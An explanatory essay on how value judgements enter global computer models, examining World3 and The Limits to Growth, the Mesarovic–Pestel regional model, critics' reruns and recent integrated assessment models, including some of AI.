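# Value judgements in global models: four world models of the 1970s and today's models of transformative AI

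## How value judgements get into a computer model

In the 1970s four teams each built a computer model of the world, and their advice to governments differed. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3 and warned that population and industry would outgrow the planet and collapse before 2100 unless people stopped both from growing. Mihajlo Mesarovic in Cleveland and Eduard Pestel in Hannover divided the world into ten regions and warned of regional disasters, including mass starvation in South Asia. A group at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina argued that poor countries could meet their people's basic needs, mostly from their own resources, if they reorganised society for that purpose. The economist Wassily Leontief, working with colleagues for the United Nations, found no physical barrier to faster development before 2000 and concluded that the obstacles were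 political and institutional.

All four teams used much the same figures. Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982), in *Groping in the dark*, their book on a 1978 conference of global modellers, remark that the modellers of the decade depended on a single United Nations database. A good part of the teams' disagreement therefore came from sources other than the data, including rival guesses about things nobody knew and value judgements. A value judgement is a choice about what matters, to whom and how much, which data alone cannot settle.

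Two of the four models were initiated by the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants that the Italian management consultant Aurelio Peccei organised in 1968. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter in a 1982 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, the Club wanted to understand how problems such as poverty, pollution and unemployment reinforced one another, and to press for reform by bringing them to the attention of the public and its leaders. It chose the MIT and Mesarovic–Pestel teams to build the models, and the Volkswagen Foundation funded the work.

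A global model is a computer model of population, production and resources for the whole world over decades. The program starts from figures for one year, such as the number of people and the stock of factories, uses equations to calculate the next year's figures, and repeats. Each equation starts as a modeller's idea. Meadows and colleagues give population as an example. A modeller who thinks that population grows faster and faster writes dP/dt = rP, where P is the number of people, t is time and r sets the pace of growth. A modeller who thinks that it levels off writes dP/dt = (Pmax − P)rP, where Pmax is a ceiling on population that the modeller assumes before running the program. As P nears Pmax, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

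Economists have since developed a closely related kind of model, the integrated assessment model (IAM), which combines a model of the economy with a model of a physical or technical system, such as the climate or AI development, to compare policies. Some now use IAMs to study transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Value judgements can enter these models in the same five main ways as in the 1970s.

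### Five places where a value judgement can enter

A model's boundary separates the quantities its equations compute (endogenous) from those supplied from outside (exogenous) and those left out (omitted). The Bariloche team made population endogenous but omitted energy and minerals, so no run of its model could end in a shortage of either. World3 had resources that could run out, but no trade or prices. None of the seven global models that Meadows and colleagues compare had an equation for war or political stability. A boundary can also bias a debate unintentionally. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3, by leaving out property, class conflict and the inequality of power between states, turned ecological limits into a problem for managers.

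Aggregation means treating many people, countries or goods as one average. Economists often go as far as using a representative agent, an imaginary average consumer who stands for everybody. World3 treated the whole world as a single region. An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose that a person needs 2,200 calories a day, and that every 100 calories below that adds one death a year per thousand people.

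| | People | Calories per person per day | Gap to the need | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 million | 3,400 | +1,200 | 0 |
| South | 100 million | 1,600 | −600 | 600,000 |
| Both as one average | 200 million | 2,500 | +300 | 0 |

Both versions have the same amount of food, which is enough for everybody. The bottom row shows no famine because averaging offsets the South's shortage with the North's surplus, as if the surplus had already been shipped south. A ten per cent better harvest in the North would raise the average to 2,670 calories without giving the South any more food. Mesarovic objected to talk of "average" food requirements for this reason, arguing that what matters is whether food can reach the places that need it.

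Finer detail is not always better. Donella Meadows, who worked on World3, built four versions of its population, with 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups, and found that four groups were enough for the team's question. Averaging is harmful when it merges people who fare differently and the choice of policy depends on that difference.

The objective function is the quantity that a model maximizes. World3 had none, because it only traced what would follow from its assumptions. The Bariloche team chose life expectancy at birth. In climate IAMs the objective is usually human wellbeing, added up over people and years. Adding it up requires choosing a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms count for less than present ones, and welfare weights, which set how much each person's consumption counts. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller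 and Ankel-Peters, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that put a money value on the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Fewer than 5% of those published from 2020 to 2025 gave extra weight to losses in poorer regions. Leaving such weights out is also a choice, because it counts a dollar lost by a subsistence farmer the same as a dollar lost by a banker.

Closure is the choice of which quantities the modeller fixes and which the equations solve for. Leontief's team fixed a target for income growth in the poor regions and solved for the investment it required, which came to between 30 and 40% of those regions' output. Had the team fixed investment at its existing share, the same equations would have given slower growth. A reader would take the first result as a call for drastic policy and the second as a forecast of continuing poverty.

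Modellers also have to decide what to assume in the reference run, which is presented as what happens if nothing is deliberately changed. The World3 team assumed that medicine and farm yields would keep improving as long as the economy could pay for them, because societies had already adopted the technologies involved. It left recycling and pollution control as options for the user to switch on, since no one could say when the world would adopt them. That choice is defensible, but a team with more faith in governments would have included some recycling and pollution control and got a milder reference run.

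Value judgements can also enter through the time horizon, the last year that the model covers. World3 ran to 2100, while Leontief's team drew its conclusions for the years up to 2000. The team's finding of no physical barrier in the twentieth century and World3's collapse in the twenty-first can therefore both be true. Stopping early gives no weight to the people who live later, but it may still be the honest thing to do if the equations are only reliable for twenty years.

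### Values, uncertain facts and conveniences of method

As the last example shows, a value judgement is easily confused with an uncertain fact or a convenience of method, and it helps to ask what would settle the matter. How much a death in 2080 should count against a death today is a value judgement, which no measurement can settle. How much copper is left in the ground is an uncertain fact. So is the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input or task can replace another; below 1, the scarce one limits output. Economists build it into a production function, a formula giving output from capital, labour and other inputs. Perhaps nobody knows the right elasticity for copper in 2050, but evidence can narrow the range. A convenience of method is a shortcut that more time, data or computing power would make unnecessary, such as treating the world as one region because regional figures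 would take another year to collect.

The philosopher of science Mathias Frisch (2013) found that integrated assessment models of climate change have three kinds of problem. They rely on conjectures about how economies respond to warming that have no evidence behind them, on simplifications that nobody can justify empirically, and on assumptions that reflect the modeller's values. He concluded that such models may be useful as "toy models" but are highly problematic as tools for finding the best policy.

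When economists describe an emissions path as "optimal" and value-neutral, they present a judgement about winners and losers as a calculation. It is also a mistake to treat every heated dispute as a clash of values. Zito Guerriero and colleagues give the example of green technology forecasts, which are often politicised although the parties disagree only about what will happen.

In practice these categories overlap. The only explanation Donella Meadows could find for the fury over World3's physical limits was that people accept high or low limits according to their culture and ideology. Choices made for convenience can also involve value judgements. Several of the 1970s teams discussed including politics and culture in their models but left them out. They cited missing data, but also said that such factors would make the model less credible, a concern that has more to do with professional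 reputation than with mathematics.

Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, also describe a subtler route, through the priorities that guide ordinary modelling work. A national weather service cares more about rain at home than about wind over Antarctica, so its modellers accept shortcuts that worsen the Antarctic forecast and reject those that worsen the domestic one. Later modellers add parts that compensate for the errors of earlier parts, and after ten years nobody wants to risk removing the old shortcut, because the whole model might then perform worse. With other priorities, the same knowledge would have produced a somewhat different model and results. Parker and Winsberg do not think this leads directly to wishful thinking, because the modellers choose which quantity to get right, not what its value should be. But it is often infeasible to go back and remove the influence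 of those priorities.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have argued since the middle of the last century that even a modeller who wants only to get the facts right still has to make a value judgement. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the point that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

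The obvious reply is that scientists can report a probability without accepting any hypothesis and leave the decision to others, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. His answer works only if people can be unsure of their own probabilities. Parker and Winsberg observe that an ideal reasoner could not be, but it is plausible enough that real people can. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument. She rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments and argues that they cannot avoid value judgements.

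The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term *inductive risk* for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas extended the idea to the earlier steps of choosing methods, sorting data and interpreting results. Her examples are experiments that test whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some undosed animals get cancer anyway, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces more false negatives, in which a dangerous chemical passes as safe, and fewer false positives, in which a harmless one looks dangerous. Reducing both errors requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

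Ernan McMullin, another philosopher, held that weighing such consequences is the job of those who apply the science. Douglas replied that they cannot weigh choices they never see, because researchers make these choices long before any result reaches a public official. Her reply applies especially well to computer models, which contain hundreds of such choices.

Global modellers faced inductive risk whenever they lacked data on something they thought important. Some guessed and others left it out. Donella Meadows favoured guessing, because leaving something out implies that it does not matter, which the modeller may know is false. For example, a team may suspect that there is a limit to how much pollution the planet can absorb. Including a guessed limit could discourage harmless growth in poor countries, while omitting it could encourage ruinous growth. How much evidence the team should require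 before including the limit depends on which error is worse. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses the same problem for climate economists, who must decide how to represent a possible catastrophe whose likelihood they do not know.

### When an assumption is sensitive

A large model contains far too many assumptions for anyone to argue over them all, so it matters which ones the conclusion depends on. Modellers usually call an assumption sensitive if changing it moves the output. Donella Meadows, answering for the World3 team in *Groping in the dark*, called an assumption sensitive only if changing it "changes the policy conclusions we would draw from the model". Many changes to World3 could move the population in 2000 by 25% up or down, but she counted nearly all of them as insensitive, because the modelled world still grew past its limits and the same policies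 still steadied it.

In the example of the two regions, the North's better harvest raises the average by 170 calories but doesn't change the advice, so the advice is insensitive to the size of that harvest. It is sensitive to splitting the average in two, which changes the advice from doing nothing to shipping grain or helping the South to buy it. Sensitivity depends on the question, however, and the split makes no difference to somebody who asks only whether the world's farms grow enough food.

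When a model's results are sensitive to an assumption, what the modellers should do depends on the kind of assumption. If it is about an uncertain fact, they should research it. If they made it for convenience, they should build a better model. If it is a value judgement, they can only show what follows from each option and leave the choice to the people accountable for it.

A weakness of the test is that a team tends to vary the assumptions it already doubts. Critics of World3, including a group at the University of Sussex, ran trials on it that Meadows admitted her own team, given its biases, would never have thought of. She considered most of the trials meaningless but learned about the model from them, and she recommended that the sponsors of any model give it to "its strongest ideological enemies" for testing.

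## World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3 grew out of system dynamics, a method for studying companies that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s. Forrester, an electrical engineer who had moved to MIT's school of management, wanted to explain, for example, why firms swing between hiring and layoffs, which happens because managers react late to a change in sales, and then too strongly. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome and sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home. The sketch became World2, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that developed it into the larger World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers two years before the technical report came out. The book sold ten million copies, according to Brian Hayes, who rebuilt the model for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American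 Scientist, 2012).

### How the model works

A system dynamics model consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of people alive. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or takes from it, as births and deaths do to a population. At every step the program computes

new stock = old stock + length of the step × (inflow − outflow)

World3 has stocks in five sectors: population, industry, farming, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The flows that change these stocks also depend on them, which creates feedback loops. Some loops reinforce growth. More people have more babies, who later become parents, and factories make machinery for more factories. Other loops hold growth back. When population rises and nothing else changes, there is less food per person, more people die and population falls again. Around 1970 the reinforcing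 loops were much stronger. World population was growing by 2.1% a year, fast enough to double in 33 years, and industrial output by about 7%.

The sectors also limit each other. Factories use up resources, and as the best ores run out, mining needs more capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Factories supply the tractors and fertiliser that farms depend on, but they also emit pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. Rising income lowers the number of children people want, though the team assumed this takes a generation or two.

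Delays of this kind cause growth in World3 to run past its limits before it stops. For example, the team's study of the insecticide DDT showed that if the world had begun to cut DDT use in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, the level in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 value only in 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before it acts therefore suffers a good deal more harm. The same delay would matter much less if growth were slow.

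Hayes translated the program line by line and counted about 150 equations. Only 33 track stocks and flows, and these are hard to dispute. The world's population, for instance, can change only through births and deaths. The other equations describe influences and contain more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Many of these involve choices that a reader of the book would never notice. For example, food, health services, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy. The team multiplied the four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding them would also have been reasonable, and would have given different death rates in a crisis.

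The team guessed where it had no data. For example, nobody knew how global pollution would affect life expectancy, so the modellers drew several possible curves and ran the model with each. The choice of curve did not change the general pattern of the results, and they settled on one in which ten times the 1970 level of pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times that level does a great deal.

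World3 treats the world as one region, with one class of long-lived pollutants (including lead, mercury and stable pesticides) and one generalised resource that stands for every metal and fuel. As the average person gets richer, resource use per person rises steeply and then levels off at about seven times the 1970 world average, following a curve fitted to the American pattern.

### The runs

For World3's reference run, called the standard run, the team assumed that human values and the working of the economy would stay as they had been since 1900, and that the world in 1970 had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. The curves roughly follow the historical record up to 1970. Population and industry then keep growing until mining takes so much capital that industry can no longer replace its worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, and so do farming and health care,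 which have come to depend on fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, because many people are young and have yet to have children, and then drops as the death rate climbs. Meadows and colleagues warned readers not to take the dates literally, but they were confident that growth would stop well before 2100.

The team then tested whether technology could prevent the collapse. Each measure took effect in 1975.

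| What the team assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Present trends continue (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling that cuts the need for new resources per unit of output to a quarter (to represent plentiful nuclear power) | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farms and cities have taken all the arable land |
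| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control as above, with perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these measures together | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution at about the same time, before 2100 |

In the run with doubled yields, each unit of output causes a quarter as much pollution as before, but industry grows so fast that it soon produces four times as much, and pollution returns to its earlier level. World average industrial output per person almost reaches the American level of 1970 before it falls.

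Next the team tried limiting growth itself. Making births equal deaths from 1975 was not enough, because industry kept growing until it had used up the resources. When the team also stopped industrial capital from growing in 1985, the simulated world was stable for some decades and then declined as resources ran short. To reach a lasting equilibrium, the team also had to assume that resource use and pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter of their 1970 values, people came to prefer services to goods, machines lasted longer, and capital went into growing enough food for everybody and protecting the soil even where this was unprofitable. With these policies the population settled only slightly above its 1970 size. Life expectancy was nearly 70 years, and people had more than twice as much food each as in 1970. Average income was about $1,800, three times the world average of the time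 and half the American one.

No government can make births equal deaths overnight, and *The Limits to Growth* called that rule an experimental device. In a looser version, couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control, while industrial output per person stays at about the 1975 level. The world still reaches a steady state, with more people and lower incomes than in the stricter run, though incomes are higher than in 1970. When the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, they no longer lead to a steady state. During the 25-year delay, the modelled world uses as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the policies, and shortages follow before 2100. *The Limits to Growth* based its call for urgency on this comparison.

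### Value judgements presented as physics

*The Limits to Growth* is open about one value judgement. It says that calling some runs "better" than others means "inserting our own values and preferences into the modeling process", and it looks for a world that avoids sudden, uncontrollable collapse and can meet everybody's basic material needs. That goal is a choice, though most readers would agree with it. In the run with doubled yields, a generation or so lives very well and later generations suffer. World3 has no objective function to rank that run against a steady, modest one, so the team ranked them by putting stability first.

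The time horizon was another choice, which *The Limits to Growth* partly acknowledged. It proposed planning for about 70 years, the expected lifetime of a child born the next day, and explained that the longer a society wants an equilibrium to last, the fewer people and factories it can have. A government that cares only about the next 20 years would have almost no reason for urgency. Looking far beyond 2100 would make the advice stricter, since resources are slowly used up even in the equilibrium run.

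Leaving out regions had a larger effect on the policy advice. The modellers recognised that a food crisis would kill mostly people in poor countries, while a shortage of minerals would hurt industrial countries most, but a model with one average person cannot show either. It also cannot show which countries should stop growing. Average output could stay at its 1975 level with rich countries staying rich and poor ones staying poor, or with rich countries giving up most of what they have. Some critics quoted in *Major Global Modeling Studies* thought that the no-growth message served the interests of the well-off, and others thought that it implied a radical levelling of incomes. Latin American listeners took the first view and built the Bariloche model in reply.

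*The Limits to Growth* expresses the hope that a world without growth would be more equal, but admits that it has no formal model of the social conditions in such a world. The Club of Rome's executive committee wrote in a commentary included in the book that poor countries would see a freeze on growth proposed by the rich as neocolonialism, and that rich countries should slow down first while helping poor ones grow faster. World3 could not be used to test that recommendation.

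*The Limits to Growth* says that its model deals only with "the physical aspects of man's activities". But much of the model is about behaviour, including how many children people want, how much of their output they invest and how their consumption changes as they get richer. The model assumes that all of this will keep following historical patterns. The book concedes that people would greatly change their habits once incomes began to fall, and that any validity the model has ends at the point where growth stops. The collapse that made the book famous comes after that point. The concession doesn't affect the claim that growth will stop, but that claim depends on what one assumes about technology.

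### Depletion and the pace of technical progress

*The Limits to Growth* contains a formula that makes this dependence easy to see. Suppose that the known stock of a metal would last S years at the present rate of use, and that use grows by a fraction g every year. If present use is one unit a year, total use over t years comes to (e^(gt) − 1)/g, where e is about 2.718. The stock runs out when this equals S, which gives

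years = ln(1 + gS)/g

Take a metal with a 100-year supply, in an economy whose output grows by 4% a year.

| Assumption | S | g | Years until the metal runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical progress | 100 | 4% | 40 |
| Explorers find five times the stock | 500 | 4% | 76 |
| Industry cuts its use per unit of output to a quarter, once | 400 | 4% | 71 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 2% every year | 100 | 2% | 55 |
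| Use per unit of output falls by 4% every year | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 5% every year | 100 | −1% | It never runs out |

Five times as much metal adds only 36 years, because growth soon uses up the extra. This is the main lesson of *The Limits to Growth*, and it is correct. A one-off improvement has the same weakness, since cutting use to a quarter is equivalent to having four times the stock. An improvement that continues every year lowers g. At 2% a year it adds 15 years, less than the fivefold stock does. But if it slightly outpaces output growth, total future use is finite and the stock never runs out.

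In all the book's technology runs, recycling and pollution control improve once, in 1975, and then stay the same. The finding that technology only postpones the collapse depends a lot on that choice, but this doesn't show that the optimists are right. If metal use per unit of output fell by 5% a year for a century, industry would need less than 1% of the metal it uses now to make the same amount. That may be possible for some metals in some uses, but it is hard to imagine for all the materials in an economy. How long such progress can last is a factual question that nobody can yet answer, so deciding how far to rely on it involves inductive risk, since relying on it too much could lead to famine and relying on it too little could lead to needless poverty.

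The book's own figures also show how unreliable the stock can be. Known copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at constant use and 21 years if use kept growing at the rate of the time. With that growth, even five times the reserves would have lasted only 48 years, until about 2018. The world is still mining copper, because known reserves increase as companies explore and as cheaper methods make poorer ores worth digging. The team knew this and built a separate, more detailed model of a single metal that included prices, ore quality and substitution by other metals. For chromium, which had about 400 years of supply at constant use, that model gave 125 years before the metal became prohibitively expensive, against 95 years from the formula. Doubling the reserves added 20 years. Including prices therefore delayed the shortage without preventing it, but World3 had no prices, so a reader could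 not see how much they would soften the collapse of a whole economy.

### The hostile reruns

The critics concentrated on technology and prices. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) describes the two leading attacks. The first came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, which obtained the technical documentation early and published *Models of Doom* in 1973. The group argued that the team's representation of capital made the model typically overshoot and collapse, since nothing in it allowed people to adapt to changing circumstances. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist in the group, wrote that the model lacked one variable, "man". The group also found that small changes to the rate of technical progress could prevent the collapse.

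William Nordhaus, a young economist at Yale who later built the best-known climate IAM, attacked World2 in the same year. He objected that Forrester had hardly any data behind his equations and had left out the price system, which rations scarce goods and rewards people for finding new ones. He thought Forrester had modelled people as "insentient beings" who could neither limit their families nor invent anything. His sensitivity tests gave much the same result as the Sussex group's. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had turned curved relationships into straight lines and compared figures in different units.

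Two other reruns showed especially clearly how much the results depended on assumptions. In a 1972 article in *Science*, Robert Boyd rewrote World2 to match the beliefs of a technological optimist. He added a stock of technology that grew over time, raising food production and reducing resource use and pollution. The model then reached a prosperous steady state instead of collapsing. Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) kept World3's structure and looked for constants to which it was sensitive. They reported that the population collapse disappeared when they changed three economic constants by 10% each in 1975: the capital needed per unit of output, the share of output that people consume and the lifetime of machinery.

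Simple arithmetic explains this result, which doesn't prove that the model is worthless. The growth rate of industrial capital is the share of output invested, divided by the capital needed per unit of output, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that industry invests 35% of its output, that a dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital, and that machines last 14 years. Capital then grows by 4.5% a year. Now suppose that people consume 47.3% of output instead of 43%, so that investment falls to 30.7%, and that the other two constants also change by 10%, so that a dollar of yearly output needs 3.3 dollars of capital and machines last 12.6 years. Growth drops to 1.4%. These three small changes remove two thirds of the growth, and the World3 team had recommended slower industrial growth.

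The rerun therefore supports the team's claim that slower growth prevents a collapse. It also undermines the claim that governments need to act, because nobody could measure those constants to within 10%, and growth might have slowed by itself in a world slightly different from the modelled one.

Donella Meadows and her co-authors replied to the Sussex group that they had built technology into the model relationship by relationship. They left out inventions that did not exist yet because they were uneasy about basing the future on devices whose side effects nobody could assess. Their caution is reasonable, but it rests on a value judgement about whether it is worse to expect too much of future technology or too little.

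Meadows's test of sensitivity is whether a change in a model's assumptions alters the policy advice. By that test, doubling the resources hardly matters, because the case for limiting growth still holds. Assuming continued technical progress does matter, because in a world like Boyd's growth would not need to be limited. The team had not tested that assumption in the book, and its opponents did so within months, which is a good argument for Meadows's advice that sponsors give every model to its strongest ideological opponents.

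The team later moved some way towards its critics' position. A 2004 revision, World3-03, has a scenario in which technology is developed and adopted very quickly. The rising cost of the technology eventually reduces industrial output, but there is no collapse.

### Comparisons with data

*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) summarises the main comparisons of World3 with real data made since 2000. Graham Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 stayed close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared data up to 2020 with the 2004 version of the model. The closest matches were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and the run with very fast technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The stabilised world run matched worst. Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted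 35 of the model's variables to fit eight sets of data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse from resource depletion, after higher peaks than in the original standard run.

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* often cite these results as vindication. The results are evidence against the charge that World3 was fantasy, because few models from 1972 look as reasonable after fifty years. They are much weaker evidence for the collapse. Two quantities can grow almost identically for decades even if only one of them has a limit. Suppose both start at 1 and grow by about 2% a year at first, but the growth of one slows as it approaches a limit of 100. After 50 years the unlimited one has reached 2.72 and the limited one 2.67, a gap that ordinary errors in world statistics would hide. After 250 years they have reached 148 and 60.

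The World3 runs resemble each other until about now, so it is hard to tell from the data which one the world is following. Herrington's two best matches, for example, have very different endings and would call for different policies. Nebel and colleagues tuned 35 variables to eight data series, which makes a good fit easier to get and therefore less informative. Also, nobody measures "pollution" as World3 defines it, so anyone making the comparison has to choose a substitute, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide.

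The evidence should improve soon, because industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to an article on the website Resilience. A fall on schedule would support the model only if it had the cause the model gives, since a war or a financial crisis can also reduce output. An earlier recalibration by Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) found that the causes were already diverging from the model. Between 1995 and 2012, industry had been less productive than expected, services had grown much faster, and farmers had produced more food with less damage to the land. These changes reduce some of the pressures that end growth in World3.

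Guliyeva and colleagues tried to update the model by including AI. They added variables for data centre construction, connected them to pollution, and ran World3-03 to see whether the rest of the modelled world responded. It responded in the direction they expected, and they concluded that the model is a workable tool for studying the environmental effects of computing. But because they had assumed that data centres add to pollution, a run with more data centres was bound to show more pollution, so the response shows only that they connected the new parts correctly.

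The value judgement again entered through the choice of model boundary. The researchers deliberately modelled only the direct effects of building and running data centres, leaving out any effect of AI on crop yields, recycling or the speed of research. Boyd and the Sussex group had added technical progress in those areas, where a small continuing gain can change the outcome. A modeller who expected AI to speed up invention could use the same program and draw the opposite conclusion, with no better evidence.

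## The Mesarovic–Pestel model: ten regions and a choice of scenarios

Mesarovic and Pestel published the second report to the Club of Rome, *Mankind at the Turning Point*, in English in 1974. They agreed with the World3 team that growth could not go on as before, but they thought that a single world average led to the wrong diagnosis. In the Spanish edition, *La humanidad en la encrucijada*, Mesarovic and Pestel (1975) compare the world of *The Limits to Growth* to a pendulum, which has to slow down as a whole to avoid hitting its limit, and their own to a set of balls joined by springs. One ball can hit its limit while the others are far from theirs, and the springs pass the shock on.

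In a world divided into regions, disasters strike different regions at different times and for different reasons, and the regions need different advice. Rich regions should use fewer materials, while poor ones need much more growth, above all in food.

### Regions and levels

The model has ten regions: North America; Western Europe; Japan; Australia, South Africa and the other rich market economies; the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe; Latin America; the Middle East and North Africa; tropical Africa; South and South-East Asia; and China. Trade links them, so a bad harvest in one affects what the others can buy. Mesarovic and Pestel grouped countries by shared history, way of life, stage of development and the problems they were likely to face. But the model treats each region as an average, so it merges South Africa's black majority, then living under apartheid, with Australians. Mesarovic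 and Pestel noted that a detailed study of food would have to separate India and its neighbours from South-East Asia.

The model describes each region at five levels, or "strata". The lowest covers climate, land, water, minerals and living things. The second covers technology, the third population and the economy, the fourth institutions and government policy, and the fifth individuals and their needs and values.

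The program computes the lower three levels from causes and effects. To estimate hunger in South Asia, for example, it calculates the number of farm workers from the population in one-year age groups. It calculates the harvest from the number of workers and the investment in land, machinery and fertiliser, then adds imports, which depend on the region's income, the world price and how much food other regions have to sell. It converts the total into calories and protein per person, and any shortfall affects population growth.

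Mesarovic and Pestel counted about 100,000 relations in the program, compared with a few hundred in earlier models. In *Global Futures Debate 1965–1976*, Cole nevertheless judged the projections to be largely exponential extrapolations of recent trends, with modest adjustments for particular nations.

At the two upper levels, the program computes little beyond diets and a few constraints. The user supplies the rest by choosing a scenario, a sequence of possible events and political decisions. A population policy, for instance, enters as a path for the birth rate. Mesarovic and Pestel justified this with the example of a car heading for an obstacle. Someone who sees only a moving object would recommend slowing it down, but someone who knows it has a driver would warn the driver. By the same reasoning, a model that runs from 1970 to 2100 without anyone changing course leaves out a society's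 ability to respond to warnings.

### Hunger in South Asia

In the "historical" scenario, which continues past trends, the real price of food on the world market rises steadily, and deaths from starvation in South Asia increase catastrophically. *Major Global Modeling Studies* compares this with an "isolationist" scenario, in which the United States restricts food exports to keep prices down at home. Starvation then comes sooner and spreads further. World3 could not have shown this, because it had no separate countries that could restrict exports. The program does not rank the outcomes, so a user who cared only about American food prices could still prefer the isolationist scenario.

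Mesarovic and Pestel used the food figures to defend their fifty-year time horizon. In 2000, South Asia's demand for food would be about 30% above supply, a gap that looked manageable and that early planning might cut to 10%. By 2025 the gap would exceed 100%. Most studies stopped in 2000 and would have missed the disaster.

They also tested how many more people would die if South Asia delayed reducing births while relying almost entirely on its own resources. The policy they tested gradually reduced births to the level at which a population eventually stops growing. Starting it in 1995 instead of 1990 led to 170 million more child deaths by 2025, and starting it in 1975 prevented more than 500 million. No famine on that scale has happened. The lesson also depends on what the modellers chose to vary. These runs hold outside help near zero and change the birth rate, so they read as an argument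 for birth control, whereas runs that fixed the birth rate and varied food shipments would have read as an argument for sharing grain.

If a result appeared in every scenario, Mesarovic and Pestel treated it as practically certain. For example, South Asia's population would grow by a billion by 2000 with unchanged birth and death rates and by about 800 million with an effective birth control programme, so they treated an increase of at least 500 million as certain. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it works only if the set of scenarios is wide enough, as they acknowledged, and the modellers decide how wide to make it.

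### The price of delaying aid

The runs on investment aid all share a target from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. By 2025, average income in the rich market economies should be at most three times that of Latin America and five times that of South Asia and tropical Africa. Without extra aid, the ratio to Latin America rises from five to nearly eight, and the ratio to South Asia stays above twenty, even though the modellers assumed that births everywhere would fall to the equilibrium level within 35 years.

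| When rich regions give the aid | Highest yearly amount | Total by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, 1975–2025 | $500 billion | $7.2 trillion |
| Only from 2000 to 2025 | not stated | $10.7 trillion |
| Only from 1975 to 2000 | $250 billion | under $2.5 trillion |

All amounts are in 1963 dollars. Early aid is cheaper because the recipients can reinvest the income it produces, and in the last run they need no more help after 2000. Mesarovic and Pestel concluded that waiting costs nearly five times as much as acting at once, although the ratio of their own totals is about 4.3.

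The totals count a dollar paid in 2020 the same as a dollar paid in 1980, so the discount rate is zero. This was deliberate, or at least consistent with Mesarovic and Pestel's views, since they blamed heavy discounting of future costs for the rich world's dependence on cheap oil. The late programme runs 25 years after the early one. If payments follow a similar pattern within each period, the two programmes cost the same at a discount rate of 6%, because 1.06 to the power of 25 is about 4.3, the ratio of their totals. At 7%, the late programme's $10.7 trillion is equivalent to $2.0 trillion paid 25 years earlier, so waiting is cheaper.

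The advice to act at once depends on the discount rate only if one counts nothing but the donors' money. The totals leave out the extra 25 years that people in the poor regions spend in poverty if aid comes late. Counting their lost income strengthens the case for early aid, possibly enough to outweigh a discount rate of 7%. Mesarovic and Pestel would presumably have welcomed that argument, but their calculation measures the benefit to the poor only by whether the poor regions reach the target in 2025.

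Mesarovic and Pestel admitted that such purely economic calculations seem unrealistic. Investing in heavily mechanized factories could increase unemployment in poor cities, so they recommended "intermediate" technology, in which creating a job costs about as much as a worker earns in a year. They also doubted that rich countries would agree to pay.

### An optimal price for oil

The oil runs start from the exporters' interests. In each run the price rises gradually to a ceiling and stays there, and the modellers tried different ceilings. In the model, the Middle East's yearly output in 2025 was highest, at $2.7 trillion, when the ceiling was about 50% above the starting price. Above that, customers turned to substitutes. The region's wealth abroad also peaked at about this price, so Mesarovic and Pestel called it "optimal" from the Middle East's point of view.

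How firmly the model supports that price depends on what the exporters want. A government interested mainly in its own economy would lose little from a much higher price. If the price quadrupled, output in 2025 would still be $2.4 trillion, only 11% below the peak. But doubling the price would cut the wealth accumulated abroad by more than half.

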